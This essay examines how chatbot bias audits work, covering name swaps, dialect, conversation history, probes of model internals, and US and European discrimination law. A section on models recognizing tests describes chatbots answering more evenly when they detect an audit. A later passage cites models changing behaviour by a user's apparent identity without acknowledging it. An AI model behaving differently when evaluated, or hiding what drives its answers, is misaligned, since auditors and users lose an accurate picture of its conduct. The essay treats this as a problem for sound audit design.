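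Few audits use nearly that many names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tested how models treat business founders, ran each profile 25 times but used only three names for each combination of gender and origin, which it lists as a limitation. *AgentFairBench* (2026) used five names per group and dropped each in turn to check whether any single name had produced the result. Haim and colleagues used 20 first names but only one surname for each race, so repeating the test cannot separate the effect of race from the effect of the surname, such as Washington or Becker.

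An auditor who uses many names but collects few answers for each has the opposite problem. Lippens used 812 full names and reports that scores differed much more between names within a group than between groups. For example, two Central African men's names averaged 62.6 and 69.7. But each name received only about 43 scores, so chance alone would give the averages a standard deviation of two points. In a typical group of 45 names, the highest and lowest averages would be about nine points apart even if names had no effect on GPT-3.5's scores. Lippens acknowledges that some names appeared too rarely to show true differences.

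### Requests are a sample too

The effect of a name also varies between requests. Haim and colleagues found a twofold racial gap in prices for a bicycle and no gap for a chess match. An auditor who tests only bicycle prices and finds a gap can't assume that it extends to advice on other subjects.

Suppose an auditor writes ten salary questions, and women's names lower the suggested salary by $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $2,000 between questions. The standard error of that average is $2,000 ÷ √10, or about $630, so the true average effect on questions like these could be zero. Running each question a million times wouldn't help, because the effect would still vary between questions. Mahajan's 31,734 answers have a similar limit, since they cover many invented people but only one underlying request and one model.

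Priyanshu and colleagues ran 325,000 trials and handled the repetition well. They averaged the 20 trials for each user in a given condition, then compared 16 wealthy users with 16 poor ones who matched on everything else. Even 16 pairs can provide strong evidence. If wealth made no difference, all 16 gaps would point the same way only about once in 33,000 audits.

The auditor should also run every name with every request. The main experiment in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) did this, but a side experiment on the wording of instructions accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Those applications had an average baseline rating of 2.96, against 3.39 for the ones with white names, and the mismatch produced an apparent racial gap of 0.32 points. The researchers caught and reported the error.

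The main experiment covered hiring, lending and medical triage. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of its 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. A null result is informative only if the audit could have detected a gap large enough to matter. The researchers therefore reported the smallest gap they were likely to detect and stated in advance that they would treat a gap below 0.09 rating points as negligible.

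### One-word answers

To get a number from every answer, auditors often write prompts that no ordinary user would. Haim and colleagues told GPT-4 to "Reply only with the number despite not having any details", and in the chess prompts they ruled out an answer of 0.5. Without these instructions, a chatbot might ask what kind of bicycle is for sale, or give a range and explain what the price depends on. When the prompt forbids such replies and provides no other information, the name is one of the few things that can affect the number.

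Real users often give a chatbot more detail than a test prompt does. The two Denver nurses already have a job offer, and if they mention the salary, the chatbot has a figure to start from. In the hiring prompts, GPT-4 suggested about $1,000 less for female software developers than for male ones when the prompt gave no details. When the prompt said that the candidate had earned $105,000, the difference was $76 in women's favor. A test with bare prompts may therefore overstate the effect of a name on users who state their pay.

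The form of the answer also matters. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* compared rating applications one at a time with ranking them in groups, and the format shifted the results about as much as the applicant's group did. Some findings are less sensitive to format. Gaebler and colleagues normally had the model summarize each candidate before scoring, but the gaps were similar when they removed this step for GPT-3.5. Born and colleagues found higher salaries for men with both open-ended requests and a fixed task, so one-word answers can't fully explain their result.

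Testers can make the requests more realistic by having other people write them. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 study in which Choukhmane and colleagues recruited 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and ask for advice in their own words. The researchers then sent these prompts mainly to GPT-5.2. An outsider could add names to such prompts and replay them, much as OpenAI did with real chats. Volunteers writing for a study may still ask different questions than people who have a decision to make.

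Even when requests are realistic, the model behind an API may behave differently from the consumer product, which has its own instructions and memory. After the shopping study, OpenAI said that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). To find out whether the product behaves differently, outsiders would have to test it directly, which is slower because each invented user needs an account.

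### When a model recognizes a test

An employer who suspects that a résumé is fake will probably ignore it, whatever the name. A chatbot always has to respond, and if it recognizes a test of bias, it may answer more evenly than it would answer a real user. Suppose it recognizes a share r of the test prompts and shows no gap on those. If the true gap is δ, then

- measured gap = (1 − r) × δ

With r = 30%, a true gap of $2,000 would appear as $1,400.

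Lippens thought chatbot audits had the advantage that the auditor needn't worry about detection. He was probably right about GPT-3.5 when it was given one CV at a time. But when he gave it nearly identical Dutch and Black American profiles side by side and asked it to judge them by background, it replied that it could not discriminate. Haim and colleagues used names partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated someone's race. Models had therefore learned to respond differently when a question was obviously about race, even before they could reason at length about who might be testing them.

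Newer models have more clues to help them detect an audit. Audits often reuse names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, which must appear in many of the documents that models learn from. A short question that gives no detail except the name Lakisha Washington looks much more like an audit than a request for help. OpenAI has found signs that models recognize tests even when the tests replay real tasks.

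The possibility that a model recognizes the test is a bigger problem for audits that find no gap than for those that find one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended nearly $16,000 more for men, so if it recognized the test, it still gave unequal answers. But when *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* finds no racial gap in OpenAI's 2026 model, the model may treat applicants equally, or it may have learned to recognize résumé audits. Models may also overcorrect. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that training to prevent discriminatory answers may itself leave traces of bias, which could help explain why some models favor women and minority applicants.

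An auditor can look for signs that a model recognizes a bare template by testing the same names in the template and in messages that ordinary people wrote. If the gap between names is larger in the realistic messages, the model may have recognized the template. The comparison isn't conclusive, because realistic messages contain more information, which can itself widen or narrow the gap.

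## Names compared with the other signs of who a user is

Most chatbot audits change a name or state the user's group outright. Real users also reveal who they are through dialect, turns of phrase and the subjects of earlier chats. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that an auditor can't test the most convenient of these cues and apply the result to the rest, as she could if a model treated them all simply as evidence of the user's group.

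### Three kinds of cue

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) sorts cues to a user's identity into three kinds: implicit markers such as a name or a neighborhood, writing style and dialect, and stated identity, as when a user mentions that he is gay or goes to church. A chatbot with memory may have all three, but a name swap varies only the name.

Each kind of cue carries other information too. Abeliuk and colleagues accept that a name suggests class as well as ethnicity, so they don't aim for information equivalence. A job title can signal status, but it can also be relevant to the request, since a vice president of strategy may need different career advice from a clerk.

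They tested names in Chile, where researchers have ranked surnames by social class. They invented 118 users by combining 30 high-status and 29 low-status surnames with men's and women's first names. Each user gave a name in Spanish and asked for practical advice in one of nine areas, such as employment. Most differences were small and not statistically significant, but class affected the employment advice. GPT-4o mini used a more positive tone with high-status users, by 0.48 standard deviations, which means that the high-status user would get the more positive answer in about 63% of pairs. It also hedged more with low-status users. Qwen-2.5, a small open model, was more positive toward low-status users, by 0.37 standard deviations. The newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone.

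Abeliuk and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons across areas, models and measures. With nine areas, three models and about ten measures, there were some 270 comparisons for class alone, so chance would produce 13 or 14 significant results at the 5% level. The two opposite effects on tone were significant at the much stricter 0.1% level, where chance would produce less than one such result on average. They are probably real, and they show that an auditor can't assume a result from one model applies to another.

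### Dialect and writing style

A study of dialect provided the first strong evidence that models respond differently when a cue suggests a person's group than when the group is stated. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writer. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning, with differences such as "I be so happy" for "I am so happy".

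The adjectives the models associated with the African American English texts most resembled the stereotypes that white Americans reported in the 1930s. Three of the older models produced "lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid", which also appeared in those early surveys. But when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. The models also matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs and more often chose the death penalty for them in hypothetical murder trials. Other dialects and misspelled text didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing can't explain it.

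Training on human feedback had made the models' direct statements about Black people more positive without removing their response to dialect. An audit that stated the user's race could therefore have missed the problem. But these models are now old, and the experiment tested third-person fairness, because the models judged writing by someone other than the user. The format of the test can also affect the result. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) adapted the test so that models rated matching texts either separately or together, and found more dialect bias when they rated them together.

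Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared names directly with a subtler difference in style. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once adding features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" in place of "I", and once removing them. In a separate experiment, they asked the model to sign the document with a man's or a woman's name.

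The style associated with women led to plainer and less formal documents, though how much varied by model and document type. The names had almost no effect. An auditor who swapped only the names would have concluded that the chatbots wrote the same way for everyone.

But this doesn't show that real women get plainer documents. Only about 5% of messages in WildChat, the collection that supplied the requests, contain a hedge, and fewer than 1% contain a tag question. The rewritten versions therefore differed more than typical requests from women and men do. A plainer email also isn't always worse. Some rewrites may even have changed the task. When asked to compose an email "together", the chatbot offered to help and suggested a basic structure.

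### Four cues for the same group

The largest comparison of cues is by Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They built 14.8 million prompts from about 14,400 requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. Each asked for yes, no or a dollar figure, and was written so that the user's race and gender shouldn't affect the answer. The researchers sent them to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B, with one of four cues:

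- **Name:** a memory note that gave the user's first name, from one of three published lists.
- **Dialect:** the request itself, rewritten in African American English.
- **Conversation history:** an earlier chat by a real person who had reported their race and gender, from one of two collections.
- **Explicit label:** a memory note such as "User is a Black male".

For each request, they calculated how much each cue changed the average answer compared with giving no cue. They then checked whether two cues changed the answers to the same requests in the same direction. If Black names raised the salary figure a lot for nurses and a little for welders, and the label "Black" did the same, the correlation between the two sets of changes would be close to 1.

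| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different collections, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues, same race | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |

Shifts for the same group under different kinds of cue had an average correlation of only 0.66, so the choice of cue mattered more than the choice of group. Much of a name's effect seems to come from adding any name at all, whether Tyrone or a typical white name.

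Black and white users could have received unequal answers despite the correlation of 0.98. If a chatbot took $2,000 off every Black user's figure, the two sets of shifts would still have a correlation of 1.

Some of the high correlations may also come from the way the researchers calculated the shifts. Each name list had 100 Black names, but the answer without a cue came from only one to three runs, so any chance error in that baseline enters every shift. If names had no effect, the shifts from two lists would consist almost entirely of this shared error, and their correlation would still be about 0.99. Dialect had only one version of each request, so its shifts contain more error of their own, and its correlation with names would be about 0.7 if neither had an effect. The measured 0.49 is lower, which suggests that dialect acts differently from other cues. How much the shared error matters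 depends on how often the models change their answers between runs.

The direct comparisons between Black and white users don't have this problem. Tonneau and colleagues made them for each of the nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight, the model favored Black users with at least one cue and white users with another, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. The same happened with gender, also in eight of the nine. An auditor who used a single cue would disagree with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time. Dialect differed from the majority most often, and names rarely did.

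A gap can reverse direction and still be tiny. With 500,000 salary answers per race and a standard deviation of, say, $30,000, the standard error of the gap is only $60, so an audit this large could detect differences that no user would notice. Names and conversation histories usually produced gaps close to zero, while dialect and explicit labels often produced larger ones. For OLMo2, the ratios of outcomes between the African American English and standard versions were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 across the three types of advice. The dialect comparison also had no version marked as white, since the researchers compared African American English with unmarked standard English.

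To look for causes, the researchers asked each model to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 and Llama identified over 99% of users with a Black label as Black, and OLMo2 identified 65%. The models did much worse with other cues.

| Cue for a Black user | GPT-5.2 guessed Black | Llama 3.1 guessed Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit label | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Name, depending on the list | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% |
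| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Conversation history | under 2% | under 2% |

People in Gaddis's test were far better than the models at recognizing race from Black first names, so a name swap may understate a model's response to perceived race even more than it would an employer's. But the models could answer "unknown", so their figures may understate how much they infer from names.

The models' guesses about users' race still predicted their answers better than the race the researchers meant to signal did. GPT-5.2's salary figures differed by about $1,240 between users it guessed were Black and those it guessed were white, and the intended race made no significant further difference. Text difficulty, measured by sentence and word length, also significantly predicted the answers in all nine combinations. Dialect can change a model's answers even when the model does not guess that the user is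 Black. OLMo2 never made that guess about users writing in African American English, but its answers changed more with dialect than those of any other model.

### Why explicit labels find more bias

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models, in more than 10 million answers, and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. These results do not necessarily contradict the findings above, because the correlations are between the answers themselves, not between the shifts from an answer without a cue. A software engineer gets a higher salary figure than a receptionist whatever the name, and that alone makes the answers to salary questions highly correlated.

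Different cues also led to different results when the researchers compared groups. They tested for differences by gender, race and age on eight tasks, 24 combinations in all.

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
| --- | --- |
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Real conversation history | 9 of 24 |
| Group stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

The system prompt holds background instructions that the model reads before the user's message, so a name there resembles a stored name. An auditor who tested only a name there would have reported almost no differences between groups, while one who stated the user's group explicitly would have found them nearly everywhere. On two of the tasks, explicit labels reversed the difference between Black and white users that conversation histories had produced.

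Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take an explicit statement of identity as a request for a tailored answer. People rarely state their race before asking about overtime pay, so audits that rely on such statements may overstate the differences real users experience. The counts for names and conversation histories are less reliable, because the researchers used only five names and five conversations per group. A significant difference between two sets of five conversations could come from what those ten people happened to discuss.

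### What an earlier conversation changes

Conversation history is probably the most realistic cue, because every message after the first comes with a history. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a collection in which 1,396 people chatted with various models and reported their own gender, ethnicity, age and other traits. The researchers placed each conversation ahead of the same set of questions about health, the law, government benefits, politics and salaries, and recorded the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

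Unlike a name swap, this design compares groups of real people. It measures how differences in what these groups say to chatbots affect the answer to a fixed question. It doesn't isolate the effect of group membership, since nobody assigned the conversations at random.

Both models recommended lower salaries to nonwhite users than to white users with the same qualifications. Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, even though eligibility didn't depend on gender. On some topics, more than half of the questions got significantly different answers for Black and white users, or for women and men.

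That share makes the differences seem larger than they were. With thousands of conversations per question, even a small difference is statistically significant, and the researchers had chosen the health and legal questions on which each model was least certain. The largest average salary difference was just over $400. Most Black participants in PRISM came from Africa, so the racial results may partly reflect region.

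Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated the test with three other models and added a second collection of 26,521 conversations. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. The average gap in the other subjects was between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points. But recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

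The two studies report gaps of fairly similar size and differ mainly on how much those gaps matter. Comparing $342 with $20,000 exaggerates the contrast, because $342 is a difference between averages and $20,000 is the distance between extremes. Neplenbroek and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using the average difference between the salaries that Gemma 3 recommended to two PRISM users.

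| Two users | Same group | Different groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A different topic adds about $170 to $190 to the difference between two users' answers, while a different group adds $4 to $25. But this comparison can hide a consistent gap between groups. If individual figures follow a normal distribution with this much variation, a $342 gap between two groups would raise the average difference between their members by only about $22. A group can therefore be at a small but consistent disadvantage even if group membership explains little of why any two users get different answers.

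To find what did explain the answers, the researchers ran regressions on users' groups, the conversation's topic, and measures of emotion, politeness, readability and other features of the text. Topic was generally the best predictor. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches, though none of these conversations had anything to do with the job in the question.

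The topics users discuss also differ between groups. Younger people discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. People in Europe and the Americas talk about pets more often, and models were more likely to tell people who had discussed pets to see a doctor. But topic is only a partial proxy for group, since including it in the regressions typically reduced the influence of users' groups by only about 15%.

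Topic may also look more powerful than it would in ordinary use. In the second collection, most participants started from one of 560 prepared messages, and the researchers counted each message as a topic, so the "topic" often included the exact wording of the first message. Participants in both collections were paid to chat and hadn't asked the salary questions themselves.

### Can a model tell who is asking?

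Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to guess users' traits from single PRISM conversations. The table compares the model's score (roughly the percentage of correct guesses) with the score for always guessing the largest group.

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
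| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi did better than this simple rule only for English proficiency and gender. It guessed too often that users were male, young and native speakers. Zaman and Garimella had more success with country and gender, but they gave their model people's ChatGPT histories, whereas a PRISM conversation averages only three or four exchanges. A chatbot that remembers months of chats can probably guess more accurately than these tests suggest.

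Whether a model will guess who a user is is separate from whether it can. *DAIQ* gave 18 models neutral questions, such as what to know before a cruise, and asked who had written them. GPT-4.1 and Grok-4 named a group almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Models that guessed usually chose male, white, urban and well educated. Declining is sensible, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 would give every user the same advice.

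A chatbot with memory can save its guesses about a user. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for things like a gift idea or a description of the user's apartment. Depending on the model, a grader model judged that 35% to 49% of the claims about the users had no support in those facts. In a small follow-up with two invented users, most models kept adding guesses to a stored profile. If a chatbot saves a guess about a user's group, later chats will contain an explicit label, the kind of cue that produced the most differences in Weeber and colleagues' tests.

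### Looking inside the model

A model might infer a user's group even if its replies never mention it. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple program trained to predict a trait, such as the user's gender, from the numbers inside the model as it reads a conversation. In 2024, researchers reported that probes could predict users' age, gender, education and economic status from Llama 2's internal numbers, and described this as the model's internal picture of the user. But they trained the probes on conversations that a language model wrote to fit each type of user. On real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes did better than always guessing the largest group but were still often wrong.

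Even an accurate probe may only be reading the text. If a user writes about her pregnancy, the word "pregnancy" is enough to predict her gender, and a probe that finds it inside the model hasn't shown that the model worked out anything. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is the score possible from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from all of the input:

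- share of the available range = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If a probe scores 0.60 with a floor of 0.55 and a ceiling of 0.80, it has covered only a fifth of the range between them. With a floor of 0.20, it would have covered two-thirds. Garg compared four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, with a floor based on the input text alone. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. A high probe score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model represents who the user is.

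Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's internal state and seeing whether its behavior changes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that stereotypical topics could lead models to assume a different gender from the one the user had stated. Pushing the internal state toward the stated group countered this. An intervention by Yan and colleagues suppressed shifts in movie recommendations. They also combined cues to two traits, such as race and gender, and found that the combined shift was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. An auditor therefore can't add the effect of a name to the effect of dialect to estimate their combined effect.

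These interventions show that some models form something like a guess about the user and act on it. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) cites research in which leading models changed their behavior according to the user's apparent identity but rarely acknowledged doing so.

### Unequal answers without a guess

A model can also treat groups differently without identifying anyone's group. Suppose a chatbot recommends $2,000 less to anyone who has recently discussed a job search, and 30% of younger users have done so but only 10% of older users. Younger users then get $400 less on average, without the chatbot estimating anyone's age. Changing a user's name to one more common among older people would make no difference, and neither would an instruction to ignore age if the chatbot isn't using age. When Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base advice on any characteristics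 of the user, the instruction helped only with the political questions.

A model can also infer a user's gender from a name without a detectable effect on what it writes. Van Koevering and Field's probes identified the gender of the name in a request 72% of the time in a small Llama model, well above chance, but names had no significant effect on the documents in the experiment that varied the signature. Companies and critics therefore have to compare a chatbot's answers to show that it is fair or unfair, rather than rely on whether it infers users' demographics.

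## Whether a name swap estimates disparate treatment, premise by premise

When employers call Emily back more often than Lakisha, that is good evidence of disparate treatment. To draw the same conclusion from a chatbot's answers, an auditor has to accept five premises:

1. The swapped name reaches the model as users' names do.
2. It changes the user's apparent group and nothing else that matters.
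3. The other cues to group stay the same.
4. The auditor measures an outcome that matters to users.
5. A difference that the name causes is treatment because of group.

If the premises all hold, the average difference in responses between names estimates disparate treatment. Résumé audits need much the same premises, but some are easier to satisfy with a chatbot and others are harder.

### How the name reaches the model

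Outside auditors usually type the name into a prompt, whereas a real user's name may come from memory or account settings. How the name reaches the model probably makes little difference, since Eloundou and colleagues got similar results with memory and custom instructions. Outsiders couldn't easily check this, because they couldn't exactly reproduce ChatGPT's memory through the API.

A real account also contains much more than a name. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 set prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. They also sent the prompts to the same models through an API, with no information about the user. When asked for five companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of API answers and Patagonia in 91%. In people's accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%. The chatbots' background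 instructions may explain some of the difference, and the researchers didn't vary names. But if the setting changes answers this much, the effect of a name in an otherwise empty chat may not carry over to a real account.

The auditor also needs to know how often the model receives a name. OpenAI put this at 15% of chats in 2024. Multiplying the effect of a name by 15% gives its contribution to the overall gap only if names are equally likely to appear with every kind of request.

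Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of chats are about jobs, and that a woman's name lowers the share of good answers by 6 points in those chats and has no effect in the rest. An auditor who replays random chats under stored names finds an average effect of 0.6 points. Multiplying by 15%, the share of chats in which a name is visible, gives 0.09 points. But people may be more likely to reveal their names when they want help with a résumé. If names are visible in half of the job chats and a ninth of the others, the overall share is still 15%, but the effect across all chats is 0.3 points (10% × 50% × 6). The auditor would have to weight each kind of request by how often a name accompanies it, and only the company knows that.

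### What else the name changes

The second premise is safer for gender than for race. In a side experiment, Eloundou and colleagues replaced the name with a profile that read "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." and compared the answers with those for a profile that mentioned only Canada. Across 12 tasks, the rates of harmful stereotypes correlated at 0.98 with the rates they had found using names. We would expect this if a woman's name affects the answer mainly by suggesting that the user is a woman. The correlation isn't conclusive, because some tasks, such as writing stories, leave more room for any kind of difference, and this alone would produce a high correlation.

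Names chosen to signal race also suggest class, and models often fail to recognize the race the auditor intended. Abeliuk and colleagues therefore treat the result as a response to everything the name suggests. This fairly describes what a name swap measures, but it means giving up the claim that race produced the difference.

An auditor who wants to keep that claim can use the fact that a chatbot never tires of questions. In a résumé audit, each name gets too few replies for anyone to compare names individually. With a chatbot, she can run several hundred names a thousand times each, and ask the same model what race and class it associates with each one. She can then fit

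- average answer for a name = a + b × perceived race + c × perceived class + error

where b is the difference that goes with perceived race among names of the same perceived class. The estimate will be imprecise if nearly all the names that the model reads as Black are also names that it reads as poor. It also can't correct for traits that she didn't think to ask about, or for associations that affect the answers but that the model doesn't report.

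### Holding the other cues fixed

Chatbots suit this part of the design better than employers do. An auditor has to send an employer different résumés, but she can give a chatbot the same words under every name, as many times as she likes. If she keeps the runs separate, they also can't influence one another, as two applications to the same employer can. But if she tests the consumer product from a single account with memory on, the chatbot may store the first name and still have it when she tries the second.

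Cues in the message that stay fixed when the name is swapped can still clash with the new name. A replay may put a woman's name on a message that a man wrote, and the message may mention his wife or be phrased in a way that suggests a male writer. Eloundou and colleagues discarded the few requests that revealed gender or race, but fainter cues, such as topic and phrasing, remained.

Those fainter cues can change how much a name shifts the model's estimate of the user's race. Suppose a model treats the name and the text as independent evidence, and a Black name multiplies the odds that the user is Black by four, compared with a name that suggests no race.

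| Probability that the user is Black, from the text alone | With a Black name | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 8% | 6 points |
| 13% | 37% | 24 points |
| 40% | 73% | 33 points |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points |

The name has little effect on the chatbot's guess about the user's race when the text already points strongly one way or the other. If the chatbot's answers follow that guess, a Black name could have a quite different effect in Black users' own chats than in randomly chosen chats, most of which other people wrote. The gap between groups depends on the effect in Black users' own chats, but an auditor can't pick those chats out because nobody recorded who wrote them.

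This matters less for strongly gendered names. More than 98% of the Americans with each name on OpenAI's gender list share the gender it suggests, so the name multiplies the odds of that gender by about 50. Even if the text made the model 90% confident that the user was a man, a woman's name would reduce that to about 15%. Real models may not combine evidence exactly this way, but the calculation suggests that a mismatch between a name and its chat is a bigger problem for studies of race than for studies of gender.

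### Whether the outcome matters

An employer's callback matters to the applicant, but a difference between two chatbot answers matters only if one is worse in a way that affects the user. Many audits use a grader model to make that judgment. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) collected real users' opinions of personalized reports from an AI research tool, then tested whether four such models could predict which parts the users had disliked. For every disliked part there were two that the same user had liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the graders did significantly better than that.

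Spotting a stereotype is easier than predicting one person's taste, and the ratings from OpenAI's grader agreed well with those of human raters on gender stereotypes. But those raters hadn't asked the questions, so while they could judge whether a pair of answers looked sexist, they couldn't judge whether either answer had helped the person who asked.

Abeliuk and colleagues suggest measuring several aspects of each answer, because a difference may show up in some and not in others. Their list includes how rich the vocabulary is, how much the chatbot hedges, whether it omits important information, whether the facts it gives change with the user, and any figure it recommends. They also advise choosing the measures in advance, because an auditor who tries twenty will usually find one that differs and can report only that one.

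Recommended figures are the easiest to interpret, but even they don't measure a loss directly. If a chatbot tells women to ask for $2,000 less, users follow half of that change, and employers pass on half of the resulting reduction in what women ask for, women end up with $500 less. Measuring the real loss would require tracking users through the negotiation. For most purposes the recommended salary is good enough, because worse advice is a disadvantage even if some users ignore it.

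### "Because of" in American law

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) is the main American authority on what it means to treat someone differently "because of" sex. The Court ruled that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII's ban on sex discrimination. It asked whether the outcome would have been different but for the employee's sex, a test that involves altering a single fact and checking whether the result would differ. If an employer fires a man who is attracted to men but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing. A but-for cause need not be the only cause or the main one.

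A name swap resembles this test, but it changes the name rather than the user's sex. The two changes are equivalent only if the chatbot reacts to the name because of the sex it suggests, so the legal argument depends on the second premise.

An accurate generalization about women doesn't justify treating an individual woman worse. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, an employer required women to pay more into its pension fund because women tend to live longer. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, even though the policy was meant to treat women and men fairly as groups. By the same reasoning, an employer that used a chatbot to set salaries couldn't defend a lower salary for Maria by showing that women usually accept less.

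Treating men and women equally on average is not a defense either. In *Bostock*, the Court imagines an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. He may treat women and men equally as groups, but each firing breaks the law. A chatbot could likewise recommend $2,000 less to women in some jobs and $2,000 less to men in others, and these differences would cancel out in an audit that reported only the average.

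Unlike a résumé auditor, a chatbot auditor can estimate the effect of a name on one person's request. If the salary figures given in answer to one nurse's question have a standard deviation of $5,000, and the auditor runs the question 200 times as Maria and 200 times as Mark, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $500. A difference of $2,000 would then be four standard errors from zero. An auditor who tested thousands of requests this way would still need to limit false alarms, as Kline and colleagues did when they flagged companies.

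Intent is a harder obstacle. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that disparate treatment must be intentional, and presumably nobody at a chatbot company decided that Maria should get a lower figure. The company couldn't necessarily excuse itself by saying it doesn't know users' sex. According to *Bostock*, an employer who sets a rule that makes hiring depend on sex violates the law even if he never learns an applicant's sex. But that employer set the rule on purpose, whereas a model may pick up a pattern from its training text without anyone intending it. The case for intent would be stronger if the company had found the pattern in its own tests and not corrected it.

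Title VII also applies to employers. A hospital that uses a chatbot to help set pay has to comply, but a chatbot company that advises a nurse about her salary is not her employer. Even proof that her name had a large effect on the advice would therefore not normally show that the company had violated Title VII. Lenders and landlords have to comply with separate laws on credit and housing, so the answer may be different when one of them offers its customers a chatbot.

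### Direct discrimination in Europe

European law has a closer equivalent to what a name swap measures. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain that direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment, doesn't require intent and usually can't be justified by a good purpose. For example, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps predict claims.

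A chatbot that reacts to names uses a proxy for sex or ethnicity. Using a proxy counts as direct discrimination only if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected trait, as pregnancy is to sex. Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, which is how closely the proxy tracks the trait, from proxy use, which is whether the proxy significantly influences the outcome. A name can have proxy capacity without being used as a proxy, since a model can detect a name's gender without that affecting its answer. A name swap tests only proxy use, so a claimant would need other evidence of proxy capacity, such as birth records showing who has the name.

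British judges require an exact match, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected trait. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men had to pay between those ages, so the policy was direct discrimination. A penalty for women's names would probably not meet this test, because a few men have them too. The EU's court has been more flexible, holding that a ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs at work may be direct discrimination on grounds of religion, even though someone could wear a large sign for political reasons.

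Weerts and colleagues think that most of the cases fit a but-for test of whether the criterion would apply to the person if she didn't have the trait. Names meet this test fairly well for sex, since a woman called Jessica can plausibly argue that her parents would have chosen another name for a boy. The argument is weaker for ethnicity, because many people have names that are common in several groups. In *Jyske Finans*, the EU's court refused to presume someone's ethnic origin from their country of birth alone, and it might be equally reluctant to presume it from a first name.

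A claimant could argue instead that the model inferred her sex from the name and treated her worse as a result. European law also recognizes direct discrimination when a protected trait influences a decision-maker's thinking, even subconsciously. But judges have developed that idea case by case in decisions about people, and Weerts and colleagues find no clear test in those cases that would apply to a machine.

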